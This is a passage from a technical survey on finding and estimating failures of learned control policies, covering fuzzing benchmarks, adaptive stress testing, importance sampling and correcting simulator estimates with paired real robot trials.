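The searches could change one number in the task with the car in the valley, 15 in the task with the two-legged walker and 63 in the task with the self-driving car. Kang and colleagues ran every method five times per task on the same hardware and counted only failures that passed their feasibility check with a second policy.

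They chose policies that seldom fail, with failure rates of 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% in random conditions. These rates are still much higher than that of the simulated humanoid that fell once in 110,000 rollouts. Random search finds a failure of the walker about once every 60 rollouts, so the comparison can't show how well the methods would find failures that are much rarer.

The main measure was the number of unique crashes. Two crashes counted as different if either the starting condition or the resulting movement differed. This definition is generous, since a car hitting the same wall from two starting points a centimeter apart would count as two crashes.

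### Speed and yield

The table gives averages over the five runs. Yield is the share of tests that led to a unique crash.

| Method | Walker: tests run | Walker: unique crashes | Walker: yield | Driving: unique crashes | Driving: yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3% | 291 | 15.2% |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8% | 157 | 6.6% |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6% | 195 | 9.0% |
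| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0% | 188 | 7.9% |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 140 | 6.3% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3% | 77 | 3.8% |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on all three tasks, but random testing came second on the walker, finding more than seven times as many crashes as three of the purpose-built methods. On the car in the valley, where the search controls a single number, MDPFuzz found only 2% more crashes than random testing.

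Much of the difference on the walker comes from speed. A random test took about a tenth of a second, so any calculation between tests took up much of the budget. SeqDivFuzz ran only a sixtieth as many tests as random testing. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also stopped within eight hours, because they drop seeds so readily that they run out. CureFuzz's crash count was exactly 1,000 in every run, the same as its number of starting seeds, so the total may be limited to one crash per seed.

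QDFuzz had the highest yield on the walker but found fewer crashes than random testing because it ran less than a third as many tests. This would change if the tests were slower. At the measured yields, QDFuzz would overtake MDPFuzz if each rollout took 0.2 seconds longer, a delay that a more detailed simulator could easily add. On a physical robot, where a test may take a minute and damage the machine, yield is nearly all that matters.

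The yield may not stay the same on another task or with a small budget. On the driving task, where a test took about 18 seconds and all six methods ran roughly 2,000 tests, MDPFuzz had the highest yield. Mazouni and colleagues started their quality-diversity search with 1,000 random tests. With that setting, a lab that can run only 200 trials on a real robot would never finish the random phase.

When the budget is a number of tests instead of hours, a search method isn't penalized for slow calculations. *DiCriTest* (2025) compares its own search method with random testing on an equal number of tests. The method's rate of finding critical scenarios was 37% higher than random testing's on the walker and 172% higher on aircraft collision avoidance.

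Kang and colleagues also measured how early the crashes came, using the area under the curve of crashes found against time. For the walker, QDFuzz beat random testing on this measure, although random testing had found more crashes by the end of the 12 hours. QDFuzz's running total averaged about 4,500 crashes over that period, compared with about 4,000 for random testing. With a shorter time limit, QDFuzz might have come second.

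A third measure of efficiency, the average number of mutations per unique crash, is easy to misread because it probably counts only the steps from a seed to a failing condition and leaves out unsuccessful attempts. On the car in the valley, MDPFuzz needed about one mutation per crash, although only 1.3% of its tests caused a crash. SeqDivFuzz is among the best on this measure, even though it found the fewest crashes on two tasks.

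### The software version can reverse a ranking

He et al. had earlier run CureFuzz and MDPFuzz on the same walking task, also for 12 hours, and CureFuzz found 658 crashes to MDPFuzz's 126. But in the comparison by Kang et al., CureFuzz found 1,000 and MDPFuzz found 11,945.

The most likely reason is that He et al. used the original version of MDPFuzz, whose analysis step took 0.97 seconds on the walker, compared with 0.011 seconds for CureFuzz. When a rollout takes a tenth of a second, that delay cuts the number of tests run in a given time to about a tenth. Mazouni and Gotlieb also found errors in the original code. One of them filled the pool for a navigation task with the final states of rollouts instead of the starting states, so many later tests began at or near a collision. Published rankings of search tools therefore partly reflect how well the tools were programmed.

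### What counts as a different failure

Most of MDPFuzz's crashes on the driving task were alike. Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes into clusters of similar movements. MDPFuzz's 291 crashes formed two clusters, random testing's 157 formed about six, and G-Model's 188 formed about ten. On the walker, QDFuzz and random testing each had about 16 clusters and MDPFuzz had 13. A closer look at a few falls suggested that the clusters corresponded to different kinds of fall. In one cluster the robot fell forward while moving slowly, and in another it fell backward.

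The number of clusters of starting conditions is harder to interpret. Random testing scored 2.0 on all three tasks, although it draws conditions from the entire space. The method of choosing the number of clusters compares each point with its own cluster and the nearest other one, so it needs at least two clusters, which probably makes 2.0 the lowest possible score. The method also finds separate clusters only where there are gaps between them. On the walker task, SeqDivFuzz's 97 falls formed eight clusters on average, and MDPFuzz's 11,945 formed two. SeqDivFuzz may have covered more ground, or it may only have found a few scattered patches of a region that MDPFuzz filled.

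He and colleagues instead divided the range of each number into equal parts, which turns the space into a grid, and counted the cells that contained a crash. The result depends heavily on the size of the cells. For one driving policy, CureFuzz beat MDPFuzz by 10 cells to 9 when each range had five parts, and by 89 to 30 when the same crashes were counted with 100 parts per range.

Kang and colleagues argue for combining methods because different methods found almost entirely different starting conditions. Combining methods is sensible, but the low overlap is weak evidence for it, because two random searches would hardly overlap either. In Mazouni and colleagues' version of the walker, each of the 15 numbers selects one of four kinds of ground, which allows about a billion courses. If 1.6% of them make the robot fall, about 17 million courses fail, and two random searches that each found 8,000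 of these would share about four. A better test of whether two methods complement each other is whether their failures belong to different clusters of movement.

### How much the results vary between runs

On the driving task, the guided methods' results varied widely from run to run. MDPFuzz averaged 291 crashes with a standard deviation of about 160, and QDFuzz averaged 195 with a standard deviation of about 133. Random testing averaged 157 with a standard deviation of only 7. If MDPFuzz's results follow a bell curve, about one run in five would find fewer crashes than random testing's average.

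A fuzzer's results vary more because its later tests depend on its earlier ones. An early mutation that leads to a dangerous junction may produce hundreds of related crashes, and a run that misses the junction finds none of them. The five repetitions are too few to tell whether MDPFuzz is better than QDFuzz on this task. A tester who runs a fuzzer once and finds few failures may have been unlucky.

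### When the reward gives no guidance

Most of these methods use reward to guide the search, which works poorly for well-trained policies. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of a cart that has to balance a pole for 500 time steps. Every success earns 500 points, so the reward can't show which successes came close to failure.

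Their method, Prior Random Testing, uses the tester's knowledge of the task instead. For each number that describes a starting condition, the tester names the value that should make the task hardest. For example, the cart starts off center with the pole already leaning and moving. The method tests such conditions first, then spreads its tests evenly in case the tester guessed wrong.

To generate a test, the program finds the number whose earlier values leave the largest gap and places a new value in that gap. It then considers only earlier tests with similar values for that number, finds the largest gap among the remaining numbers, and repeats this until it has set them all. The program tries the ends of a range early. For example, if the range is 0 to 1 and the earlier values are 0.2 and 0.6, a value halfway between them would be only 0.2 from each, but a value of 1 would be 0.4 from the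 nearest, so the next test goes at or close to 1. If the hardest value lies in the middle of the range, as for a car starting at the bottom of a valley, the program swaps the middle and the ends.

This process doesn't use the results of earlier rollouts, so a lab could write out the whole list of tests in advance and run them in parallel or in whatever order is most convenient.

Lin and colleagues tested policies that failed in between 0.06% and 0.23% of random conditions, which is much less often than those in the 12-hour comparison. They repeated each search 20 times and measured the average number of tests before the first failure:

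| Task | Prior Random Testing | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | Quality diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 63 | 492 | 2,341 | 2,183 | 1,617 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 70 | 533 | 616 | 614 | 567 |
| Driving out of a valley | 444 | 2,177 | 96 | 1,502 | 656 |
| Humanoid walking | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,117 | 1,789 |

Prior Random Testing needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. On the pole task, MDPFuzz needed nearly five times as many tests as random testing, probably because without a useful reward it kept making small changes to conditions the policy could already handle. On the spacecraft task, the reward was misleading because some successful landings far from the failures also earned low rewards.

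MDPFuzz did best in the valley, where low rewards surrounded the failures and led the search to them. Lin and colleagues had also expected the failures to be in the middle of the range, but they were some way from it. However, MDPFuzz's 96 tests do not include the 2,000 successful rollouts it received as seeds. If these count toward the budget, it needed more tests than Prior Random Testing and about as many as random testing.

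The advantage is least certain for the humanoid, whose starting condition has 47 numbers. Prior Random Testing had the lowest average, but its leads over CureFuzz and quality diversity were not statistically significant. Knowing that the extremes are hardest is also less helpful here, because there are $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) combinations of extremes.

These results are consistent with MDPFuzz's success in the 12-hour comparison. Once a fuzzer has found a failure, it can quickly produce thousands of variations of it, which raises its total but doesn't help it find the first failure.

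### Choosing a method

1. **Start with random testing.** It requires no tuning, and it gives an unbiased failure rate, the time per rollout and a set of seeds for a fuzzer. With a failure rate of 1%, 1,000 rollouts should produce about ten failures. If rollouts take a fraction of a second, random testing may be all that is needed for a first round of repairs.
2. **Compare the cost of a rollout with the cost of the search.** For very fast simulations, use random testing or the simplified MDPFuzz. For slow simulations or real robots, choose by failures per test, and measure this in a short trial on the actual task, including any tests the method needs to get started.
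3. **Count the numbers the search can change.** Random draws cover one or two numbers well. With a dozen or more, guidance becomes more valuable, but first check whether the reward differs among successful rollouts. If it doesn't, use Prior Random Testing or replace the reward with a score for near misses.
4. **Match the method to the purpose.** To show that a policy can fail at all, use Prior Random Testing. To collect as many failures as possible in a fixed time, use MDPFuzz. For varied failures to retrain on, Kang and colleagues recommend QDFuzz or SeqDivFuzz, though SeqDivFuzz may return very few. With quality diversity, try more than one set of behavior measurements: in the walker experiments by Mazouni and colleagues, changing them reduced its advantage over random testing from 30% to 11.5%.
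5. **Repeat the search.** Run it at least five times with different random seeds, and report the spread as well as the average. Pool the failures from all the runs before sorting them into failure modes, since each run may have found a different group.

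## Finding the most probable failure and estimating how often failures occur

The number of failures found depends on the search method as much as on the policy. In the 12-hour comparison, MDPFuzz found a new fall in 3.3% of its tests of the walker, while the same policy failed in 1.6% of random conditions.

To judge risk, a tester also needs a probability model of the disturbances, the $p(x)$ in the definition of failure probability. In a model for a drone, gusts might follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 meter per second. The tester can fit the model to logs or base it on expert knowledge. The tester can then search for the most probable failure, which is useful for deciding what to repair. The tester can also estimate the total probability of all failures, which matters more for deciding whether to use the policy.

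### The most probable failure

The usual method for finding the most probable failure is adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe in detail. It looks for the sequence of disturbances $x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}$ that solves

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T\in E$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the simulation at time step $t$ and $E$ is the set of failure states.

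Suppose a drone hits a wall if three successive gusts push it toward the wall by a total of three standard deviations. The probability density of a gust of $x$ standard deviations is proportional to $e^{-x^2/2}$. Three gusts of one standard deviation each give $e^{-3/2}$, or 0.22. One gust of three standard deviations and two of zero give $e^{-9/2}$, or 0.011. Both sequences cause a crash, but the first is about 20 times as probable. When a failure depends on the total push, the method therefore favors long runs of moderate disturbances over a single extreme one.

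Lee and colleagues turn the search into a decision problem, in which an adversary chooses one disturbance per time step and receives a reward:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the rollout ends in failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without failure}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the adversary gets the highest reward by finding the most probable sequence that ends in failure. The bonus $R_E$ must be large enough that even a very improbable failure gives a higher reward than a safe rollout. The miss distance $d$ is the score for near misses. The reward does not depend on severity, so a scrape and a head-on crash get the same bonus.

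### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Lee and colleagues were testing a compiled program whose internal state they could not read or set. They controlled the simulator's random number generator instead. Before each time step, the search supplies a random seed, a number that fixes the disturbance the simulator will draw. (These seeds are unrelated to the starting conditions that a fuzzer keeps in its pool.) Supplying the same seeds again reproduces the rollout exactly. The search builds a tree of seed sequences by repeating four steps:

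1. Starting from the beginning of the rollout, follow the seeds with the highest scores. A seed's score is its average total reward so far, plus a bonus that is larger for seeds the search has seldom tried.
2. Sometimes try a new seed instead. In these experiments, a point in the tree that the search had visited 100 times would have about 25 seeds to choose from.
3. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the rollout with random seeds.
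4. Add up the rewards and update the average for every seed along the path.

The search returns the best rollout it has found. Its weakness is that seeds have no meaningful order. Seed 41 may produce a light breeze and seed 42 a storm, so the search can't learn that a slightly stronger gust would be worse.

A neural network that chooses the disturbances directly can learn such relationships. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared such a network, trained with deep reinforcement learning, with tree search on a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's sensors. The collisions found by deep reinforcement learning were more probable than those found by tree search, and finding them took fewer simulator steps. Much of the difference in probability arose because tree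 search left small random disturbances throughout the rollout, and each one lowered the rollout's total probability. The car followed a rule-based driver model that ignored anyone not yet in the road, so both methods found collisions with pedestrians who stepped off the curb quickly.

In that study, the adversary's reward replaced the true log-probability with $-\log(1+M)$, where $M$ is the distance of a disturbance from its average, in standard deviations. This substitute can change which failure the search selects. In the drone example, three gusts of one standard deviation each reduce the adversary's reward by a total of $3\log 2$, or 2.1 points, while a single gust of three standard deviations reduces it by $\log 4$, or 1.4 points. The search would choose the single gust, which is 20 times less probable. For disturbances that follow a bell curve, the correct penalty is $M^2/2$.

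Adaptive stress testing can also be applied to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) give the example of a neural network that balances a pole on a cart while an adversary pushes the cart. They warn that the method needs accurate models of everything in the scene and may find a failure that is only locally the most probable. They add that the probability of the most probable failure is an upper limit on the probability of every other failure. But this limit applies to each failure separately, so a million other failures, each a tenth as probable, could together be 100,000 times as probable as the one the search reports.

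### Tests of an aircraft collision-avoidance system

The best-known application is to ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of it for the US Federal Aviation Administration. ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table that its designers computed in advance from a mathematical model of aircraft encounters, rather than using a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning. The results therefore provide evidence about the search method, but little about how learned policies fail.

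A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The adversary controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. Lee and colleagues also ran a differential version of the search, which simulates two systems side by side and rewards the adversary when one fails and the other doesn't. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was designed to replace.

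| Failure sought | Encounters searched | Near collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails with two aircraft | 100 | In 18 encounters |
| ACAS X fails with three aircraft | 100 | In 25 encounters |
| ACAS X fails and TCAS doesn't | 2,700 | 28, from 10 encounters |
| TCAS fails and ACAS X doesn't | 2,700 | 39, from 22 encounters |

Random simulation found no near collisions in the same computing time, in a test on two-aircraft encounters.

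Some of the failures were useful to the developers. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots reacted, so one then climbed toward the other. In another, three aircraft received conflicting coordination messages and instructions to hold the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this rare problem and were working on it.

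The differential search is also a natural way to look for regression faults, with the retrained policy as the system under test and the old policy as the baseline. The baseline avoided every failure that the search returns, which is good evidence that success was possible. The number of encounters is a better basis for comparing two systems than the number of near collisions, because the search kept up to ten rollouts per encounter and many were probably variations of each other.

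None of these counts is a failure rate. The search chose the pilots' movements to cause a near collision, and it found one in 18% of two-aircraft encounters. In about six million randomly simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in only 0.017%.

The probability densities that Lee and colleagues report for individual failures, such as $5.3\times10^{-18}$ for the altitude crossing, aren't failure rates either. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, warn that readers can easily mistake such numbers for proof of exceptionally low risk. A density depends on the units of measurement. In the example with three gusts, if each gust has a standard deviation of 1 meter per second, the density of the most probable crash is 0.014. In centimeters per second, it is a million times smaller,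 because each gust contributes a factor of 100. The probability of a crash, which happens when the gusts add up to at least three standard deviations, is 4.2% in either unit.

### Unavoidable and repeated failures

Adaptive stress testing has two well-known faults. It tends to find failures that no controller could have prevented, and it finds the same kind of failure repeatedly. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports both faults in a simulation with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25 failures, a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped. This happened partly because the failure criterion counted any approach within half a meter, even if the car was standing still.

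To exclude unavoidable failures, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules for assigning blame after a crash. Their new reward counted a collision only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set share of the rollout. They tested this with one car and one pedestrian, drawing 1,000 sequences from each trained adversary. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most collisions. In a typical one, the pedestrian walked into the side of a car that was slowing down. With the new reward, the car broke the rules in every collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the time. In one, sensor errors kept it from stopping for a pedestrian directly in front of it.

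To reduce repetition, they paid the adversary more for failures that looked different from earlier ones. The program cuts two paths into the same number of segments, finds the center of each segment, and averages the distances between matching centers. Both searches ran for the same number of iterations:

| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
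| Car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

The search now found failures that an engineer could fix, but 15 of the 25 were still unavoidable because this experiment did not include the blame rules. Rewarding variety also means the top result may no longer be the most probable failure. The blame rules have a smaller side effect because the search still looks for the most probable failure among those that are the car's fault. But they require a formal definition of proper behavior, which few robot tasks have.

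Limiting the adversary's own behavior is another way to avoid trivial crashes. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, trained an adversary to drive one car. It had to make the cars behind it crash into each other while staying safe itself, so it could not simply ram them. The other cars used rule-based cruise control with lane changing. The comparison was with the cross-entropy method. The table gives the average number of crashes found in 1,000 simulations:

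| Scenario | Reinforcement learning | Cross-entropy method |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-lane highway | 155 | 118 |
| Single-lane line of cars | 104 | 528 |

Reinforcement learning found more crashes per simulation than the cross-entropy method only on the multi-lane highway, where the adversary could steer as well as brake. But its simulations there took 7.2 seconds each, compared with 2.2 for the cross-entropy method, which therefore found about two and a half times as many crashes per second. Chang and colleagues conclude that the learned adversary's maneuvers were more realistic, but the difference from normal driving varied too much between runs to confirm this. Their reward also has no term for how probable a maneuver is, so the results show that these crashes can happen but not how often to expect them.

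### Importance sampling

To estimate a failure rate without waiting for rare failures, a tester can make dangerous conditions more common in the test and then correct for the difference. Suppose wet floors make up 1 in 1,000 of a robot's working conditions. A tester runs 200 rollouts, 100 of them on wet floors, and the robot falls 30 times, always on a wet floor. Wet floors were 500 times as common in the test as in use, so each fall counts as 1/500 of a fall. The estimated failure rate is $30/500/200$, or 0.03%.

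This technique is called importance sampling. Let $q(x)$ be the distribution used for the test, and let $\mathbb{1}_F(x)$ equal 1 if condition $x$ causes a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$P_{\text{fail}}=\int \mathbb{1}_F(x)\,p(x)\,dx=\int \mathbb{1}_F(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The last expression is an average over conditions drawn from $q$. The tester can therefore draw $n$ conditions from $q$, run the policy in each, and calculate

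$$\hat{P}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}_F(x_i)\,w(x_i),\qquad w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This gives the right answer on average as long as $q$ gives nonzero probability to every condition that occurs in use and causes a failure.

For a second example, suppose a single disturbance follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the robot falls whenever it exceeds 4. The true failure probability is about 0.00003. In 1,000 ordinary trials, the tester would see no falls about 97% of the time. Now the tester draws the disturbance from a bell curve centered on 4 instead. About half the trials end in a fall, and each fall gets the weight

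$$w(x)=\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}}=e^{8-4x}$$

A fall at a disturbance of 4 counts as 0.00034 of a fall, and one at 5 counts as only 0.000006, because larger disturbances are much rarer in use. With 1,000 trials, the estimate has a relative error of about 7%. Ordinary sampling would need about 7 million trials to reach the same accuracy.

The 7% covers only the error from using a limited number of trials. It doesn't include errors in the probability model, and estimates of rare-event probabilities are very sensitive to that model. If the actual standard deviation is 1.25 instead of 1, the failure probability is about 0.0007, or 22 times as high.

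### How a missed failure mode lowers the estimate

Suppose the same robot also falls when the disturbance is below −4, but the tester doesn't know this. The true failure probability doubles. Samples centered on 4 will practically never fall below −4, so the tester will still report about 0.00003, with the same apparent error of 7%. The formula is still correct on average, but only because a sample below −4, though almost impossible, would have an enormous weight. In any real test, the estimate will be about half the true value, and the tester won't be able to detect the error from the samples.

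Failure modes are easy to miss even in simple problems. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives a two-dimensional example with three failure regions. A sampler that rarely drew extreme values missed the third region while adapting to the other two, and its estimate was clearly biased. The paper's remedy is to sample from a distribution with heavier tails, which produces extreme values more often.

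Another safeguard is to draw some of the conditions from the original distribution. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the samples comes from $p$, no weight can exceed $1/\varepsilon$. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to calculate a high-confidence bound on the failure probability. This bound would not be possible if a single sample could have unlimited weight.

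The mixture limits how large the weights can get, but it is unlikely to find the missing failures. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 samples in the example come from the original distribution. The chance that any of them falls below −4 is about 0.3%. If one does, its weight is 10, and the estimate jumps to 0.01, about 160 times the true value. If none does, the estimate is still half the true value. A valid upper bound has to allow for missed failures, so it will be far above 0.00003 unless the tester runs many more trials.

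### Sampling from a learned failure policy

For a robot that faces a new disturbance at every time step, choosing $q$ by hand is impractical. Lipkis and Agogino, who work at NASA, get it from adaptive stress testing. They train an adversary that can start from any state and chooses the most probable disturbances that lead to failure. They call this a failure policy. At each time step, the test then draws a disturbance from

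$$q(x_t)=\varepsilon\,p(x_t)+(1-\varepsilon)\,p\big(x_t-\pi^*(s_t)\big)$$

where $\pi^*(s_t)$ is the disturbance that the failure policy chooses in state $s_t$. With probability $\varepsilon$, the disturbance is an ordinary one. Otherwise, the program draws an ordinary disturbance and adds the failure policy's choice to it. This formula assumes that ordinary disturbances average zero. The weight of a rollout is the product of the ratios $p(x_t)/q(x_t)$ for all its time steps.

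Lipkis and Agogino tested the method on a problem with a known answer. A simulated aircraft drifts sideways in gusts as it approaches a runway, and fails if it lands too far to either side of the center line. The aircraft has no controller, so a formula gives the failure probability, $4.02\times10^{-13}$, or one failure in about 2.5 trillion landings. After 25,000 training rollouts and 10 million weighted ones, the estimate was $3.25\times10^{-13}$, 19% too low. Ordinary sampling would probably have produced no failures in a trillion landings.

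The estimate's standard deviation was $1.38\times10^{-13}$, so a 19% error could easily be due to chance. But the standard deviation may be too small, because the method skews the gusts and not the starting positions. According to the formula, about half of all failures begin with the aircraft so far off center that only about one start in 10 million is that far out. The estimate therefore depends heavily on one or two rollouts. Drawing more of the starts from far off center, and weighting them to correct for this, would make the estimate more reliable.

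Lipkis and Agogino found that adversaries that had not finished learning consistently underestimated how often failures occur. A fully trained adversary can also miss failures, since it learns only the more probable failure from each starting state. They recommend checking that training has converged and using ordinary random trials to get a separate upper bound.

Long rollouts can also make the weights very large. In the runway test, $\varepsilon$ was 0.05, which limits the ratio at each step to 20, but the product over ten steps can still reach $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion. The tester could limit the whole weight to 20 by deciding once per rollout whether to use ordinary disturbances throughout, and calculating $q$ for the complete sequence instead of step by step.

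In a test of the version of ACAS X for small drones, Lipkis and Agogino report that a failure policy caused a near collision in 97% of rollouts. Sampling from this policy is therefore a promising way to find failures. But no formula gives the system's true failure rate, so the test can't show whether the method's estimate of that rate would be right.

### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

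A failure policy takes a lot of training and needs a model of the disturbances at each time step. Uesato and colleagues instead skew only the starting conditions, using the same predictor that sped up their search for failures. They trained this predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the policy. Its inputs are the starting condition and information about the version, such as how far training had progressed.

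This works if the same conditions are difficult for both weak and strong versions of the policy. Suppose an early version of the humanoid policy fails 1,000 times as often as the final one, but in the same kinds of pose. The predictor can then learn which poses are risky from 1,000 times as many failures. Its predictions can all be ten times too high for the final version without changing which poses the test selects, because the selection depends only on the relative risk of different poses.

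To estimate the failure rate, the program draws an ordinary starting condition $x$ and keeps it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of failure. It runs the policy only in the conditions it keeps, so the discarded ones take almost no compute. A condition with a predicted risk of 25% has a 50% chance of being kept, and one with a risk of 0.01% has a 1% chance. The program weights each failure by the inverse of that chance, so a failure in the second condition counts 50 times as much as one in the first.

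The program uses the square root because a rollout's outcome is partly random. If the program selected conditions in direct proportion to their risk, it would run too few of the many low-risk conditions, and an occasional failure in one of them would have a very large weight. Uesato and colleagues prove that the square root gives the smallest variance when the predictions are correct.

They measured how many rollouts each method needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time:

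| Task | Ordinary sampling | With the failure predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 14-fold |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

Estimating the failure rate saves far fewer rollouts than finding a single failure does, because an estimate also has to cover the less risky conditions. The savings still made the humanoid test practical, since ordinary sampling would have needed more rollouts than the policy's entire training.

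The estimates were also useful for choosing between policies. Among 50 saved versions of the humanoid policy, the one selected using the predictor was over three times as reliable as the one selected using ordinary sampling.

If the predictor underestimates the risk of some kind of failure, the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Such underestimates are less likely because a predictor trained on weaker policies tends to overestimate risk, and the humanoid predictor gave higher risks to unfamiliar poses. Uesato and colleagues also suggest running ordinary sampling alongside the predictor, and using the result from ordinary sampling if it finds at least several failures. At worst, this doubles the amount of testing.

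### Weighted trials on robots

Importance sampling is now used for learned robot policies, including on hardware. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used it to evaluate a walking policy trained by reinforcement learning for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. In simulation on varied terrain, the policy failed about 3.6 times in 10,000 rollouts. At that rate, ordinary testing would need roughly 280,000 rollouts to measure the failure rate to within about 10%.

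Their test on a real arm is a warning about small samples. A VLA had to pick up a banana and put it down, and its weighted failure rate over 50 trials was 11.15%. When the weights are unequal, a few trials determine most of the result. The effective sample size measures how much information is left:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size would be 50 if all 50 trials had the same weight, and about 4 if one trial had half of the total weight and the others shared the rest equally. In the banana test it was 12.44, so the 50 trials gave about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. The improved system in the same study had a weighted failure rate of 3.72%. In a sample of 12, the difference between the two rates amounts to less than one failure. A tester who reports a weighted failure rate should always give the effective sample size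 too.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

An accurate estimate in simulation can still be wrong about the real robot. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this by running some trials twice, once in reality and once in a simulated copy of the same scene. Their method, SureSim, combines these pairs with many additional simulations. In its simplest form, the estimate of average performance is

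$$\hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the average score over $N$ additional simulations. The second is the average difference between the real score $Y_i$ and the simulated score $f_i$ over the $n$ pairs.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulations. In 50 other scenes, each run both in simulation and in reality, it succeeds 82% of the time in simulation and 68% of the time in reality. The simulator overestimates the success rate by 14 percentage points in these scenes, so the corrected estimate is 80% minus 14 points, or 66%. The real trials alone would give 68%, but the policy's simulated success rate was 82% in those 50 scenes and 80% in the 1,000 simulations, which indicates that the 50 scenes were slightly easier than average.

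The correction works however bad the simulator is, because the paired trials measure the simulator's error. SureSim also calculates a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. A 90% interval contains the true average at least 90% of the time if all the scenes are drawn at random from the same distribution.

The interval is still correct when the simulator is bad, but it is wide. Simulation helps only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. If the real and simulated scores vary equally, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them.

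Badithela and colleagues tested policies trained by imitation on a real Franka arm that picked up household objects, using 60 paired evaluations:

| Policy | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy trained on one task | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π0, three starting positions | −0.05 | None |

For the first policy, 700 additional simulations narrowed the average 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. More simulations can narrow it only so far, because uncertainty about the simulator's error remains. In the last row, π0 did well from all three positions, and the simulator could not predict the small remaining differences.

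To improve the correlation, the researchers used the same random seed for the policy in both halves of a pair. They also ran each simulation from 20 slightly different starting positions within a 2-centimeter square and averaged the scores, because the exact position of a real object is hard to reproduce.

The guarantee assumes that the objects in the real trials and the additional simulations are random draws from one distribution, which was only approximately true in these experiments. The real trials used about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, while the additional simulations used objects from a separate online collection. Badithela and colleagues made the two sets more similar by removing online objects that had no counterpart in the real set. A tester can avoid this problem by listing all the scenes first, simulating every one, and choosing at random which to repeat on the robot.

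SureSim estimates average performance, so it is poorly suited to rare failures. If the simulator misses a fault that affects one real rollout in 1,000, that fault has a 94% chance of not appearing in 60 paired trials. Even if the real and simulated outcomes agree in all 60, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 5% of cases under the usual bound for zero disagreements. Showing that a real robot fails less than once in 10,000 rollouts would still take tens of thousands of real trials, or other evidence that the simulator is accurate on those rare failures.

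## Testing camera-guided robots with edited images and learned simulators

SureSim pairs real trials with simulated copies of the same scenes, but these copies are hard to make for robots that act on camera images. A physics simulator can calculate the joint angles and terrain heights that ANYmal's controller uses, and the real robot fell under the same disturbances as the simulated one. But even a small color image of 320 by 192 pixels contains 184,320 numbers, and a policy may respond to any of them, including those that depict a shadow or a poster on the wall.

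*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes three obstacles to using a physics simulator for camera-guided robot policies. Somebody has to find or build a realistic 3D model of every object. Soft objects and people are hard to simulate accurately. Making the simulated images look like those from the robot's cameras can take an expert months.

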